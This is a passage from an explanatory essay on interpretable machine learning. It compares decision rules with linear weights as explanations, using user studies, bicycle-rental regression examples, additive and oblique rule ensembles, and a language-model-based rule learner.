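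Bin Rawshan and colleagues give two likely reasons why rules did better on mushrooms. The relations in the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree happened to be slightly smaller than the wine tree. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

In the prediction task, weights had an advantage for wine only when people worked from memory. The instructions may have contributed to this, because only the tutorial on weights suggested concentrating on the features that usually matter most as a shortcut. It gave the example that a lot of vinegar taint in a wine usually means Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high.

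Readers scored 11 percentage points lower on wine and 15 lower on mushrooms when the rules were hidden. The claim that anybody can apply a rule by hand therefore depends on their being able to see it. The size of the explanation had no significant effect, but the study compared only small trees and short tables.

Even the better group succeeded in changing the network's answer on wine less than half the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to prediction accuracy, because guessing gets half of the predictions right but doesn't have a 50% chance of finding a change that works. People also got no feedback in this part of the study, so they couldn't learn from failed changes.

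### How people reasoned

In the interviews, some students used the weights for rough arithmetic, ignoring small contributions and estimating whether the rest came to more or less than zero. Others skipped the multiplication. They remembered only whether each factor was positive or negative, and looked at on-screen bars to see whether the values were high or low. One student knew that a wine with high alcohol, low vinegar taint and low pH would be Type 2.

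Students given the rules traced a path through the tree. When they worked from memory, they made mistakes if they forgot a feature or a cut-off. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72, and a mistake like that can lead to the wrong branch. With weights, someone who forgets the exact size of a factor may still remember its direction.

With weights, some students calculated how far a feature had to change to flip the answer. For a mushroom with a total of 290 and a factor of 90 for height, the height had to fall by more than 290/90, or about 3.2, so one student lowered it by 4. Others picked a feature they thought was influential and changed it until the answer seemed likely to flip. With the tree, students moved a value across the cut-off at the top or the last one on the path. With either explanation, some repeated a change they had made before.

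### What a simulated reader adds

The main study recorded people's answers but not their reasoning. To estimate the reasoning, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation. In its memory, a factor or cut-off is easier to recall if the simulated reader has used it often and recently. CoXAM chooses between the strategies from the interviews by weighing success against effort:

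`value of a strategy = chance of success − γ × expected time`

A high γ describes someone who dislikes spending time on the task.

The researchers tuned CoXAM separately to each participant's answers. Its simulated accuracies were typically within about 2 percentage points of the real ones for predicting and within 5 or 6 for changing. Because CoXAM was reproducing the same answers it was tuned on, this match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for new people would be.

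The next table contains CoXAM's estimates of how accurate each strategy is for predictions, which nobody observed directly:

| Simulated strategy | Wine, visible | Wine, memory | Mushrooms, visible | Mushrooms, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the tree | 72% | 66% | 75% | 63% |
| Rough arithmetic with weights | 49% | 49% | 65% | 61% |
| Direction of weights only | 76% | 74% | 49% | 56% |

If these estimates are right, weights helped with wine because a rough impression of them was enough. Rough arithmetic did no better than guessing, perhaps because the larger numbers in the wine data made the arithmetic harder. When CoXAM had learned both forms, it mostly chose the tree, because tracing it took about 9 seconds and using weights took about 11. These times rest partly on assumptions, such as one second to read an item and two to do a calculation, so they are poor evidence that real people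 preferred the tree for its speed.

The simulations are more informative about why rules did so badly when people had to change the answer on wine. With the tree visible, moving a value across one of its cut-offs changed the tree's own prediction 61% of the time, but the network's only 33%. The corresponding figures for a rough impression of the weights were 56% and 50%. Much of the problem was therefore that the tree imitated the network badly near its own cut-offs. A tree that made the decisions itself would avoid this mismatch, but in the simulations 39% of the changes failed to alter even the tree's prediction.

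### Why crossing a cut-off may not be enough

A cut-off in a rule shows when that rule stops applying, but the prediction may stay the same because another rule may then give the same result. Rules are therefore less suited to contrastive questions than their explicit cut-offs make them look, although Bin Rawshan and colleagues introduce them as the form that shows when a result will change.

The following rules show how this happens. Students mentioned the cut-offs in the interviews, and the predictions in the remaining branches of the tree are invented.

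```
Rule 1: IF alcohol > 11 AND vinegar taint < 0.56
        AND sulphates > 0.5                         THEN Type 2
Rule 2: IF alcohol > 11 AND vinegar taint < 0.56
        AND sulphates <= 0.5                        THEN Type 1
Rule 3: IF alcohol > 11 AND vinegar taint >= 0.56   THEN Type 1
Rule 4: IF alcohol > 9.8 AND alcohol <= 11
        AND vinegar taint < 0.33                    THEN Type 2
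Rule 5: IF alcohol <= 9.8 AND vinegar taint < 0.33  THEN Type 1
Rule 6: IF alcohol <= 11 AND vinegar taint >= 0.33  THEN Type 1
```

Suppose wines A and B both have an alcohol content of 11.5 and sulphates of 0.77, but A has a vinegar taint of 0.30 and B has one of 0.40. Rule 1 applies to both, so both are Type 2.

| Change to one feature | Wine A | Wine B |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol down to 10.5 | Type 2 (rule 4) | Type 1 (rule 6) |
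| Alcohol down to 9.5 | Type 1 (rule 5) | Type 1 (rule 6) |
| Vinegar taint up to 0.60 | Type 1 (rule 3) | Type 1 (rule 3) |
| Sulphates down to 0.45 | Type 1 (rule 2) | Type 1 (rule 2) |

Suppose a winemaker asks why a wine is Type 2 rather than Type 1. "Because its alcohol is above 11" is a good answer for wine B but wrong for wine A, which would still be Type 2 with an alcohol content of 10.5. The right cut-off for wine A is 9.8. Rule 1 covers both wines, but they need different explanations depending on whether the vinegar taint is below 0.33. Rule 1 includes neither that condition nor the 9.8 cut-off.

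Changes can also cancel each other out. Lowering the sulphates to 0.45 changes wine A's class to Type 1, but lowering the alcohol to 10.5 as well changes it back to Type 2. A reader has to trace the whole tree again for each change to find out which ones work.

With weights, the same question takes one division:

`change needed in a feature = −total / factor`

A linear model has only one border between its two predictions, so no other rule can take over. The answer may still be useless in practice. One student set the alcohol to its minimum, and the total was still positive. And if the network's real border is curved, the division may give the wrong answer for the network even though it is right for the table of weights.

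Software can trace the model for the reader and show only changes that work. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this with 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw an altered house that would have received a different prediction. A second saw a range of values for each feature, which is close to the conditions of a rule. A third saw scores for the importance of each feature, and a fourth saw no explanation.

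Only people who saw ranges estimated the prices significantly better than those without an explanation. The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other, though Röber and colleagues call ranges superior. None of them helped people predict the AI's output when it was hidden. When given all the facts about a house, people who had seen ranges also chose more often to let the AI decide. The AI was usually more accurate than they were, so they may have improved their estimates by following it more closely, without understanding it better.

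### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Rule 1 is sufficient for Type 2, because any wine that meets its three conditions is Type 2. It isn't necessary, because rule 4 leads to the same prediction. The condition "vinegar taint < 0.56" is necessary but not sufficient, because every Type 2 wine meets it, but so do many Type 1 wines. Only rules 1 and 4 together describe exactly which wines are Type 2.

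Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, measure how close an explanation comes to this ideal. They treat the conditions of an explanation as a region, meaning all the cases that satisfy them, and multiply two shares:

`score = share of cases inside with the prediction × share of cases outside without it`

Suppose there are 1,000 wines, of which rule 1 covers 300, rule 4 covers 100, and the other 600 are Type 1. Rule 1 is perfectly sufficient by itself, so its first share is 1. Of the 700 wines it doesn't cover, 600 are not Type 2, so its score is 600/700, or about 0.86. Rules 1 and 4 together score 1.

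Chen and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the region with the highest score. On an older mushroom dataset, not the one Bin Rawshan and colleagues used, it reached 0.99, compared with 0.29 for a decision tree. The comparison favours their method, which aims directly at this score, while tree learners aim at accuracy. The regions are also hard to read. With two features x and y, the test for being inside has the form

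`a x² + b xy + c y² + d x + e y + f ≤ 0`

A person can check "alcohol > 11" at a glance but would need a calculator for this. Chen and colleagues also tried box-shaped regions, which use simple cut-offs as rules do, but these scored lower.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier comparisons had favoured sometimes rules and sometimes weights, largely because they asked people to do different things and counted success differently.

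The best-known result in favour of rules comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor's conditions have to be almost sufficient for the prediction it explains:

`P(same prediction | the conditions hold) ≥ 0.95`

For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". If a similar sentence contains both, the model will almost certainly classify it as positive too. To find an anchor, the program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It tests each candidate rule on random variations of the case that satisfy the rule's conditions, and looks for one that is reliable enough and covers as many cases as possible.

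Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, a tool that explains single predictions with weights. They asked 26 students to predict what a model would do with new cases, but only if they were very confident. Otherwise the students could choose "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts income, the results were:

| | Anchor | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the students answered | 43% | 89% |
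| Answers that were right | 100% | 68% |
| Correct answers as a share of all cases | about 43% | about 61% |
| Seconds per prediction | 13 | 29 |

The students with anchors knew when their rule applied and made no mistakes, but they had little information about the other cases. Those with weights answered far more often and were often wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the second row, since people who are confidently wrong about a model don't understand it. Someone who must decide every case might care more about the third row.

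In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed the option to say "I don't know" and balanced the cases so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer instead of the model's. On income data, LIME improved accuracy by 11 percentage points. Anchors improved it by 5, which could have been chance. These estimates are too uncertain to show a difference between the methods, although the result is often read as a win for weights.

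One of Hase and Bansal's examples has the same gap as the wine rules. A model rated a review positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the model's rating after several words were changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The anchor didn't help, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations need to distinguish sufficient from necessary factors.

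Even a correct anchor can be unhelpful near the border between two predictions. The model gave one man a 57% chance of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and country. Those conditions are sufficient for the prediction, but they show only that almost any change would have altered it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that weights may be more useful in such cases.

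In a much larger study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 77% of 930 people correctly worked out the prediction of a decision tree, compared with 64% for a model with weights. But the people with weights had to multiply several decimals, add up the results and put the total into a formula with an exponent. The last step was unnecessary, since the sign of the total already determines the prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues left out this step and let their participants estimate.

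Slack and colleagues also asked what the model would predict after a small change to the case. People with trees again got 77% right, so questions about a change were no harder for them. But the researchers had chosen the change, and people only had to trace the tree once more. The tree was also the model itself rather than an imitation of it, so reading it correctly always gave the correct answer.

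Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that weights help people change a model's answer. Participants in that study edited hotel reviews to make a model less confident about whether they were fake. Those who had practised with the model's weights later lowered its confidence by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for those who had practised without an explanation. But the weights group was no better at predicting the model's answers, which fits the finding that predicting and changing are different skills. The study compared weights with other scores for individual words and with no explanation, but not with rules, so it doesn't show that weights are better explanations than rules.

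## Bicycle rentals: predicting numbers with steps

Rules have more trouble predicting a number, especially one that rises or falls steadily with a feature, than choosing between two types, as in the wine study. Molnar demonstrates this in *Decision Rules* with records from Capital Bikeshare, a bicycle hire scheme in Washington, D.C. The task is to predict how many bicycles people rent on a given day in 2011 or 2012 from the weather, the season, whether it is a working day and the number of rentals two days earlier. The daily counts range from 22 to 8,714.

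### Four classes instead of a number

RIPPER builds a list of rules one at a time, removing the cases each new rule covers. It can only predict classes, so Molnar split the daily rental counts into quartiles, four intervals that each contain about a quarter of the days.

| Class | Rentals | Width | Largest miss from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 to 3,193 | 3,171 | 1,586 |
| 2 | 3,193 to 4,551 | 1,358 | 679 |
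| 3 | 4,551 to 5,978.5 | 1,428 | 714 |
| 4 | 5,978.5 to 8,714 | 2,736 | 1,368 |

Someone who needs a number can use the midpoint of the predicted class. But for a day with 22 rentals, the midpoint of class 1 is about 1,608, so the prediction misses by almost 1,600 rentals even though the class is right. RIPPER also ignores the order of the four classes, so confusing class 1 with class 4 counts as one error, the same as confusing it with class 2.

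The result was ten rules, including the default. In this version, "before" is the number of rentals two days earlier:

| | IF-part, from top to bottom | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | before 4,780 to 5,729 AND temperature up to 26° | 3 |
| 2 | before 3,574 to 5,515 AND temperature 14° to 27° AND humidity up to 63% | 3 |
| 3 | before 3,544 to 3,915 AND temperature 17° to 28° | 3 |
| 4 | before 2,914 to 5,336 AND good weather AND temperature at least 7° | 2 |
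| 5 | before 2,169 to 4,833 AND humidity up to 72% AND working day | 2 |
| 6 | before up to 4,097 AND winter | 1 |
| 7 | before up to 4,570 AND temperature up to 13° | 1 |
| 8 | humidity at least 88% AND autumn | 1 |
| 9 | before 2,710 to 3,351 | 1 |
| 10 | every other day | 4 |

Molnar doesn't like these rules. The earlier count is in the data to adjust for the general trend in rentals, and it has a roughly linear relation to the count being predicted. A linear model needs only one weight for this, but the list uses 14 different cut-offs, spread across eight of the nine rules before the default. These cut-offs make up half of all the conditions in the list. Rule 2 starts at 3,574 and rule 3 at 3,544, which could lead a reader to look for a change between those two counts, though there probably isn't one.

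### Two days, one degree apart

On a misty day with a humidity of 75% and 4,500 rentals two days earlier, the list predicts class 1 at 13° because rule 7 applies. At 14°, no rule applies and the default predicts class 4. The midpoints of those classes are about 5,700 rentals apart, so a one-degree change moves the prediction from one end of the scale to the other, skipping the classes in between.

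Other changes move the prediction the wrong way. If the mist clears on the 14° day, rule 4 applies and the prediction falls from class 4 to class 2. If it is a working day and the humidity drops to 72%, rule 5 has the same effect. RIPPER has left the busiest class to the default rule, so even a summer day of 20° with just 1,000 rentals two days earlier is predicted to be in class 4.

A regression tree doesn't need classes, because each path predicts the average rental count of the days that match its conditions. The lecture slides *Rule-based Models* show a seven-rule tree for the same bicycle data. One rule predicts 1,798 rentals for every day up to the middle of April 2011. From the next day, the tree predicts 3,246 if the temperature is below 14° and 4,450 otherwise. The prediction for days at 14° or above therefore rises by 2,652 rentals overnight, which is faster than the scheme was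 growing.

Another rule in this tree predicts 1,698 rentals for days below 12° from 22 December 2012 onwards. It covers 1% of the data, and a reader can guess from the date that it describes the Christmas holidays. But the rule has no end date, so if the operator kept using the tree, it would predict the same low number for every day below 12° in the following years. As with the asthma rule, the mistake is easy to see once the rule is written out.

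### How many steps a straight line needs

Suppose the right prediction rises in a straight line through a range R, and k rules divide that range into equal steps. Each step covers R/k. The best constant for a step is its middle, which is wrong by up to half the step:

`largest miss = R / (2k)`

The bicycle counts have a range of 8,692, so four equal steps can miss by up to 1,087 rentals. Staying within 100 rentals takes 44 rules, and staying within 50 takes 87. Halving the error takes about twice as many rules. A straight line needs two numbers, a starting value and a slope, and has no such error.

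The number of rules needed grows faster with two features whose effects add together. Suppose temperature and the earlier count can each contribute between 0 and R rentals. If each feature is split into k intervals, non-overlapping rules need one region for every combination, or k² regions. Within a region, each contribution can vary by R/k, so the total can vary by 2R/k, and a prediction at the midpoint is off by at most R/k. Ten intervals per feature require 100 rules, and a third feature raises that to 1,000.

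Rectangles of other shapes wouldn't reduce this number. To keep the same error, a rectangle that is longer in one direction must be shorter in the other, and a square has the largest area for a given sum of the two sides.

The number of rules falls sharply if they can overlap and their predictions are added together. Ten rules for temperature and ten for the earlier count then replace 100. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) counts rules this way for additive models made of step functions, which are closely related to the additive model for pneumonia. With d features and b intervals each, such a model has d × b rules, plus b² for every pair of features with a joint effect. The drawback is that each prediction combines several rules.

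### Where to cut

Many rule learners also need the features divided into intervals. Molnar asks how many intervals there should be, and whether they should have equal widths or contain equal numbers of cases. These questions have no clear answers, and Molnar admits to having used whatever method was most readily available.

The choice of class borders changes which days the model can tell apart. With quartiles, days with 1,000 and 3,000 rentals are in the same class, while a day with 4,000 is in a different one. If the four classes had equal widths, with borders at 2,195, 4,368 and 6,541, the day with 3,000 rentals would instead share a class with the day with 4,000. A question such as "why class 1 rather than class 2?" would then be about different days.

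Molnar's OneR model shows how badly this can turn out. OneR picked the earlier count as its single feature, cut into five intervals of equal width:

| Rentals two days earlier | Predicted class |
|---|---|
| up to 1,760 | 1 |
| 1,760 to 3,500 | 1 |
| 3,500 to 5,240 | 3 |
| 5,240 to 6,980 | 4 |
| above 6,980 | 4 |

The model never predicts class 2, so it is wrong on at least the quarter of training days that belong to that class. The first two intervals give the same prediction, as do the last two, so only two borders change the prediction. An extra border around 4,000 might have let the model predict class 2.

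Cut-offs have advantages too. If someone converts the temperatures to Fahrenheit or takes the logarithm of the counts, only the number in the rule changes, not its meaning. If a faulty sensor reports 60° instead of 30°, the day crosses few cut-offs, if any, whereas a linear formula's prediction shifts in proportion to the error.

### What fits in a box

Rules are good at expressing some non-linear relations, namely thresholds and interactions. At a threshold, something really changes at a certain point, such as an age limit or a closing time. In an interaction, a feature matters only in combination with another. Rule 2 in the bicycle list has an upper limit of 27°, which may reflect that people cycle less in great heat. A linear model with one weight for temperature can't express that, because each extra degree always has the same effect.

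Smooth curves and sums are as hard to express in rules as straight lines. In the stroke example, a doctor can check whether a patient's CHADS₂ score is at least 3 by adding up a few points. Without addition, the check takes eight rules. Four of them combine an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot with one of the other four risk factors, and the rest list every way to have three of those four factors. Each rule is short and correct, but a reader of all eight might not notice that they describe a simple sum.

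Diagonal borders cause the same difficulty with two numerical features. Each ordinary condition draws a border parallel to one of the axes, so rules can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase. For a diagonal across a square, a staircase with k equal steps puts at least 1/(4k) of the square's area on the wrong side, which is 5% with five steps and 2.5% with ten.

The body mass index shows the problem with ratios. It is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so an index of 30 corresponds to 77 kg for someone 1.60 m tall and 97 kg for someone 1.80 m tall. A rule with a single cut-off at 87 kg would treat both people alike if they weighed that much, although the shorter would have an index of 34 and the taller an index of 27. Better rules would need a separate weight limit for each band of heights.

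### Straight lines inside the rules

One repair is to put a formula in the THEN-part. M5Rules and Cubist, which both go back to the M5 model tree that Ross Quinlan introduced in 1992, learn rules of this kind. With invented numbers, two of them might be:

```
IF temperature <= 26 THEN rentals = 1,500 + 150 × temperature
IF temperature > 26  THEN rentals = 8,300 - 100 × temperature
```

Unlike step rules, these rules show how one more degree changes the prediction. Below 26° it adds 150 rentals, and above 26° it subtracts 100. The reader has to do some arithmetic, and the prediction still jumps between rules, from 5,400 at 26° to about 5,700 just above it. Cubist softens such jumps by blending each formula with the one from the branch above it in the tree, so the printed formula describes the prediction less exactly.

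*A rule-based model for Seoul Bike sharing demand prediction using weather data* (2020) tested Cubist on hourly rentals in Seoul and at Capital Bikeshare. It measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for:

`R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)`

Cubist reached 0.95 for Seoul and 0.89 for Capital Bikeshare, slightly ahead of a random forest and further ahead of single trees. But the winning version for Seoul combined 41 successive rule models and then corrected each prediction using the three most similar training hours. The Capital Bikeshare version used 56 models and four hours, so in neither case can a reader follow a prediction by reading one rule. If the test hours were scattered among the training hours, the correction could also use the hours just before and after each test hour, which may have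 made the task easier than real forecasting.

Formulas don't always improve accuracy much. *Rule-based Models* compares two trees for predicting daily rentals, each with eight final groups. One predicts a constant in each group, and the other uses a straight-line function of temperature. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 871 rentals with constants and 862 with lines, both measured on the days used to train the trees. The eight constants already captured most of what a line in temperature could add, although lines using several features might have done better.

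### Adding rules up

RuleFit, from 2008, keeps the THEN-parts constant but adds the rules together, along with a straight line for each feature:

`prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ... + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + ...`

Each x is the value of a feature, and each r is 1 if a rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. RuleFit first grows many small trees and turns their paths into rules, often thousands of them. It then chooses the weights a and b that minimise

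`sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the sizes of the weights`

This penalty, known as the lasso, sets most of the weights to exactly zero, which removes their rules from the model. A larger λ leaves fewer rules.

An invented model for the bicycles could be:

```
rentals = 1,000 + 0.6 × before + 60 × temperature
          + 400 if working day AND temperature >= 14
          - 900 if humidity >= 88
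```

For a working day with 4,500 rentals two days earlier and a humidity of 75%, this gives 4,480 rentals at 13° and 4,940 at 14°. The step remains, but it is 460 rentals instead of 5,700, because the linear terms fit the trend and the rules only add what a straight line can't fit.

To find the effect of temperature, the reader has to combine its linear term with every rule that includes it. A weight of 400 on the rule for warm working days means 400 more rentals than the remaining terms would predict, not 400 more than on other days.

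Nor does the size of a weight show how much a rule matters overall. RuleFit uses this measure, where s is the rule's support:

`importance = |weight| × √(s × (1 − s))`

If the working-day rule applies to half of all days, its importance is 400 × 0.5 = 200. If the humidity rule applies to 5% of days, its importance is 900 × 0.22, or about 196. The two are nearly equal, even though the humidity rule's weight is more than twice as large, because importance also increases the more evenly a rule splits the days.

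RuleFit often keeps too many rules. The Alan Turing Institute warns that, even with the penalty, it can produce more than users can take in. Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) add in *SR4-Fit* that the rules can change from one run to the next. That is a serious weakness in an explanation, because someone who hears a different reason each time has little cause to believe any of them.

SIRUS, which Clément Bénard and colleagues adapted to regression in 2021, aims to reduce this instability. It allows cut-offs only at a few fixed points in each feature's distribution, so two cut-offs as close as 3,544 and 3,574 would usually become one. It then keeps the rules that appear in many of a random forest's trees. A second sample of days should therefore give much the same rules, but the cut-offs are coarser.

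SR4-Fit addresses the problem by keeping two versions of each rule's weight, one that fits the data and one that the method pulls towards zero, and penalizing differences between the two. If the pull is 50, a weight of 400 becomes 350 in the second version, while a weight of 30 becomes zero, which removes its rule. Murali Krishnan and Hougen report that the method was more accurate, stable and compact than RuleFit and decision trees across their benchmarks, which include eight regression datasets.

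### Ten rules out of 32,000

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) provides the best evidence of how much accuracy we lose by using a short sum of rules. Its opening example predicts household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans. A single tree with four rules had an R² of 0.28 on new cases. An ensemble of 500 trees reached 0.55, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. Ten rules extracted from that ensemble reached 0.50.

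RuleFit takes whole paths through a tree, so a tree seven levels deep yields rules with up to seven conditions. The new method can stop anywhere along a path. It chooses the stopping points and weights that give the smallest squared error within a fixed limit on the number of rules or the total number of conditions. This is a hard combinatorial problem, but an exact algorithm designed for it solved the test cases in seconds to an hour, while two commercial programs failed to solve any of them in three hours.

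Liu and colleagues then compared methods on 25 regression datasets, allowing 10 to 25 rules. Their method's R² was higher than that of FIRE, the best rival method, by about 8% when the rules came from trees three levels deep, 20% at five levels and 50% at seven. So the gain came largely from being able to shorten rules. In the median case, models with ten rules had an R² about 10% lower than the full ensembles, for example 0.45 instead of 0.50.

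Ten rules can do this much because the model adds their contributions. A decision list with ten rules can make at most ten different predictions, whereas if any combination of ten rules can apply, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sums. This helps accuracy, but it also makes a ten-rule model here much more complicated than a ten-rule RIPPER model.

The most practical form of the result is a scorecard. Liu and colleagues made one for the length of stay in intensive care, based on 21,023 admissions. The user starts from the average stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies. Two of the simplest rules are:

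```
IF more than 21 kinds of diagnosis  THEN add 1.86 days
IF at most 7 kinds of diagnosis     THEN subtract 0.85 days
```

The ten rules had an R² of 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 of an ensemble of 1,000 trees and well above the 0.21 of a single tree. All three models leave most of the variation unexplained. The rules' predictions also still change in steps. The first rule adds nearly two days when a patient goes from 21 kinds of diagnosis to 22.

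A reader can also question the scorecard's diagnosis counts. The scorecard is supposed to use facts from the first 24 hours, but hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes for billing when the patient leaves. If the counts include those codes, a long stay may be the reason for the many diagnoses, and the rule would be of little use on the first day.

### Blurred borders and slanted ones

Instead of smoothing the predictions, one can soften the conditions. In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be partly true. Suppose "warm" is completely false up to 10°, completely true from 18°, and in between true to the degree (temperature − 10)/8. "Cold" is true to whatever degree "warm" is false. There are two rules:

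```
IF cold THEN rentals = 3,000
IF warm THEN rentals = 5,000
```

At 14°, both are half true, and the weighted average is 4,000. At 13°, "warm" is true to the degree 0.375, which gives 3,750, so the prediction no longer jumps. But between 10° and 18° the two rules are just another way to write "add 250 rentals per degree", and the formula would have been clearer. The reader also loses the main convenience of a rule, that it either applies or doesn't. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025) keep sharp borders for this reason in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, arguing that soft ones make models harder to interpret.

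They change the direction of the borders instead. An ordinary condition tests one feature, whereas theirs can test a weighted sum of several, which makes the border slanted, or oblique. One example separates genuine from forged banknotes using two measurements of an image, its variance and its skewness. Both models below start from a constant and subtract points, and the sign of the total decides the class:

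```
Ordinary rules:
  start at +1.46
  -4.58 if variance > 0.295
  -12.7 if skewness >= 0.975 AND variance <= 0.295
           AND variance >= -0.918

Oblique rule:
  start at +1.79
  -3.85 if 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness >= -0.28
```

Complexity here is measured by counting the rules, the conditions and the features in each condition. The ordinary model scores 10 and the oblique one scores 4. On ten datasets, oblique rules matched the other methods' error with lower complexity every time, and on seven their complexity was less than half that of the other methods.

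The 2026 version of the method applies this to the body mass index. Logarithms turn a ratio into a difference, so the condition that the index is at least 30 becomes

`log(weight) − 2 × log(height) ≥ log(30)`

which is an ordinary weighted sum. On data from an American health survey, the method learned a condition of this type for the risk of diabetes, in effect rediscovering the index from weight and height. The resulting model was simpler than one with ordinary rules and had nearly the same error.

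This example flatters the method, because readers already have a name for the result. Most learned combinations have none. One of the conditions for house prices in California is:

```
0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms
  - latitude - 0.98 × longitude >= 84.02
```

The last two terms of the condition together seem to measure how close a district is to the sea, because California's coast runs diagonally across the map. They add about 1.2 points more for Los Angeles than for inland Fresno, so a district in Los Angeles needs roughly $23,000 less median income to meet the condition. But readers need a map and some arithmetic to find this out. In the experiments with aliens, a single new concept slowed readers more than an extra line did, and here readers have to invent the new concept themselves.

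Behzadimanesh and colleagues concede that their measure mainly reflects how much memory it takes to store a model. They expect weighted sums to take considerably more mental effort than simple cut-offs, and suggest restricting the weights to whole numbers from −5 to 5, as some medical scores do.

Their tests on 14 regression and classification datasets also show when slanted borders aren't worth using. To halve the error on Californian house prices, oblique rules needed a complexity of 20 and ordinary rules 38. On a dataset of voice recordings, one plain cut-off was enough to halve the error, so ordinary rules needed a complexity of only 3, the smallest possible for a model with one rule, while oblique rules needed 7. For the hardest target, a 75% reduction in error, oblique rules gave the simplest model on six datasets and ordinary rules on one. On six others, no method reached the target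 within the complexity limit of 100.

### Does rule research neglect regression?

Molnar writes that research on IF-THEN rules "almost completely neglects regression". This is true of the lists and sets that people usually mean when they call rules interpretable. OneR, RIPPER, interpretable decision sets and CORELS all predict classes, and Bayesian Rule Lists predict class probabilities. *Rule-based Models* likewise notes that most decision-rule methods work only for classification. The method in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, from June 2026, is still for classification only.

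The claim is wrong about the field as a whole, and Molnar's own chapter names M5Rules and refers readers to RuleFit. Rules with formulas date from the early 1990s, and work on additive rules is active. Besides the methods for predicting prices, incomes and hospital stays, there is *Causal Rule Ensemble Approach for Multi-Arm Data* (Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa, 2025), which uses a relative of RuleFit to estimate how much several treatments help different patients. All treatment groups share the same rules, but each has its own weights, so a reader can compare two treatments for one kind of patient by subtracting one weight from the other.

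Models that predict a number accurately with a single short rule are still rare. Regression trees use one rule per prediction, but they need many steps to approximate a slope. The more accurate methods add up the outputs of several rules, put a formula in the THEN-part or do arithmetic in the IF-part. The usual counts of rules and conditions don't include the arithmetic the reader has to do.

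## Language models: rules they write and rules that describe them

Language models can draw on information about a subject to write a rule's conditions in computer code or plain English, so conditions don't have to be cut-offs or weighted sums of measurements. Researchers also use rules to describe what happens inside a language model. In both uses, having few, short rules helps only if a reader can tell when the conditions are true.

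### One rule at a time

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, took SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, and replaced its search for the next rule with a request to a language model. Their method, CLIPPER, predicts "yes" or "no" and works like this:

1. The program gives every training case a weight. The default rule predicts "no", the more common class, and the program adjusts the weights so that the "yes" cases together count as much as the "no" cases.
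2. It draws up to 100 cases at random, favouring those with high weights, and shows them to the language model with the right answers.
3. The model returns one rule that predicts "yes", with its conditions joined by AND, as a short piece of code.
4. The program runs this code on all the training cases. It adds up the weights of the "yes" cases the rule covers (p) and of the "no" cases it covers (q). It keeps the rule if √p − √q is larger than the same measure for the default rule, and otherwise adjusts the default.
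5. It lowers the weights of the covered cases that the rule got right, raises those of the cases it got wrong, and goes back to step 2.

Each rule that survives gets a weight of its own:

`α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))`

Here ε is 1/(2n), where n is the number of training cases, and it prevents division by zero. To classify a new case, the program starts with the default rule's negative weight and adds the weight of every rule that applies. A total above zero means "yes".

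In one run on income data from 250 people, the first rule was:

```
IF married AND has a bachelor's degree or more
   AND works at least 40 hours a week AND age >= 30
THEN income > $50,000
```

The model first tried the rule without the age condition. Adding that condition removed two people with lower incomes without removing any high earners. The final rule covered 17 high earners and 6 others. Because high earners were a minority, each counted about three times as much as anyone else, which gives p = 0.141, q = 0.016 and a rule weight of 1.04. The default rule started at −0.57, so at this stage anyone who met the conditions had a total of 0.47 and got a "yes". The program then multiplied the weights of the six misjudged people by about 2.8, which made them more likely to appear in the next sample.

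### What the names of the features contribute

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on seven standard datasets, using an inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 1,200 training cases, the average error on new cases was:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| SLIPPER, 100 cases per rule | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER, 100 cases per rule | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER, all cases | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER, 100 cases per rule and hints | 21.7% |

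The first two rows are the fairest test of which method writes better rules, since both use the same number of cases at a time. But SLIPPER doesn't need to work from samples, and with all the data it did better than CLIPPER without hints. The hints list the best single condition for each feature, which SLIPPER's search finds in the full data, so the best version in the table combines a language model with that search. With 2,000 cases, SLIPPER using all the data was slightly ahead again.

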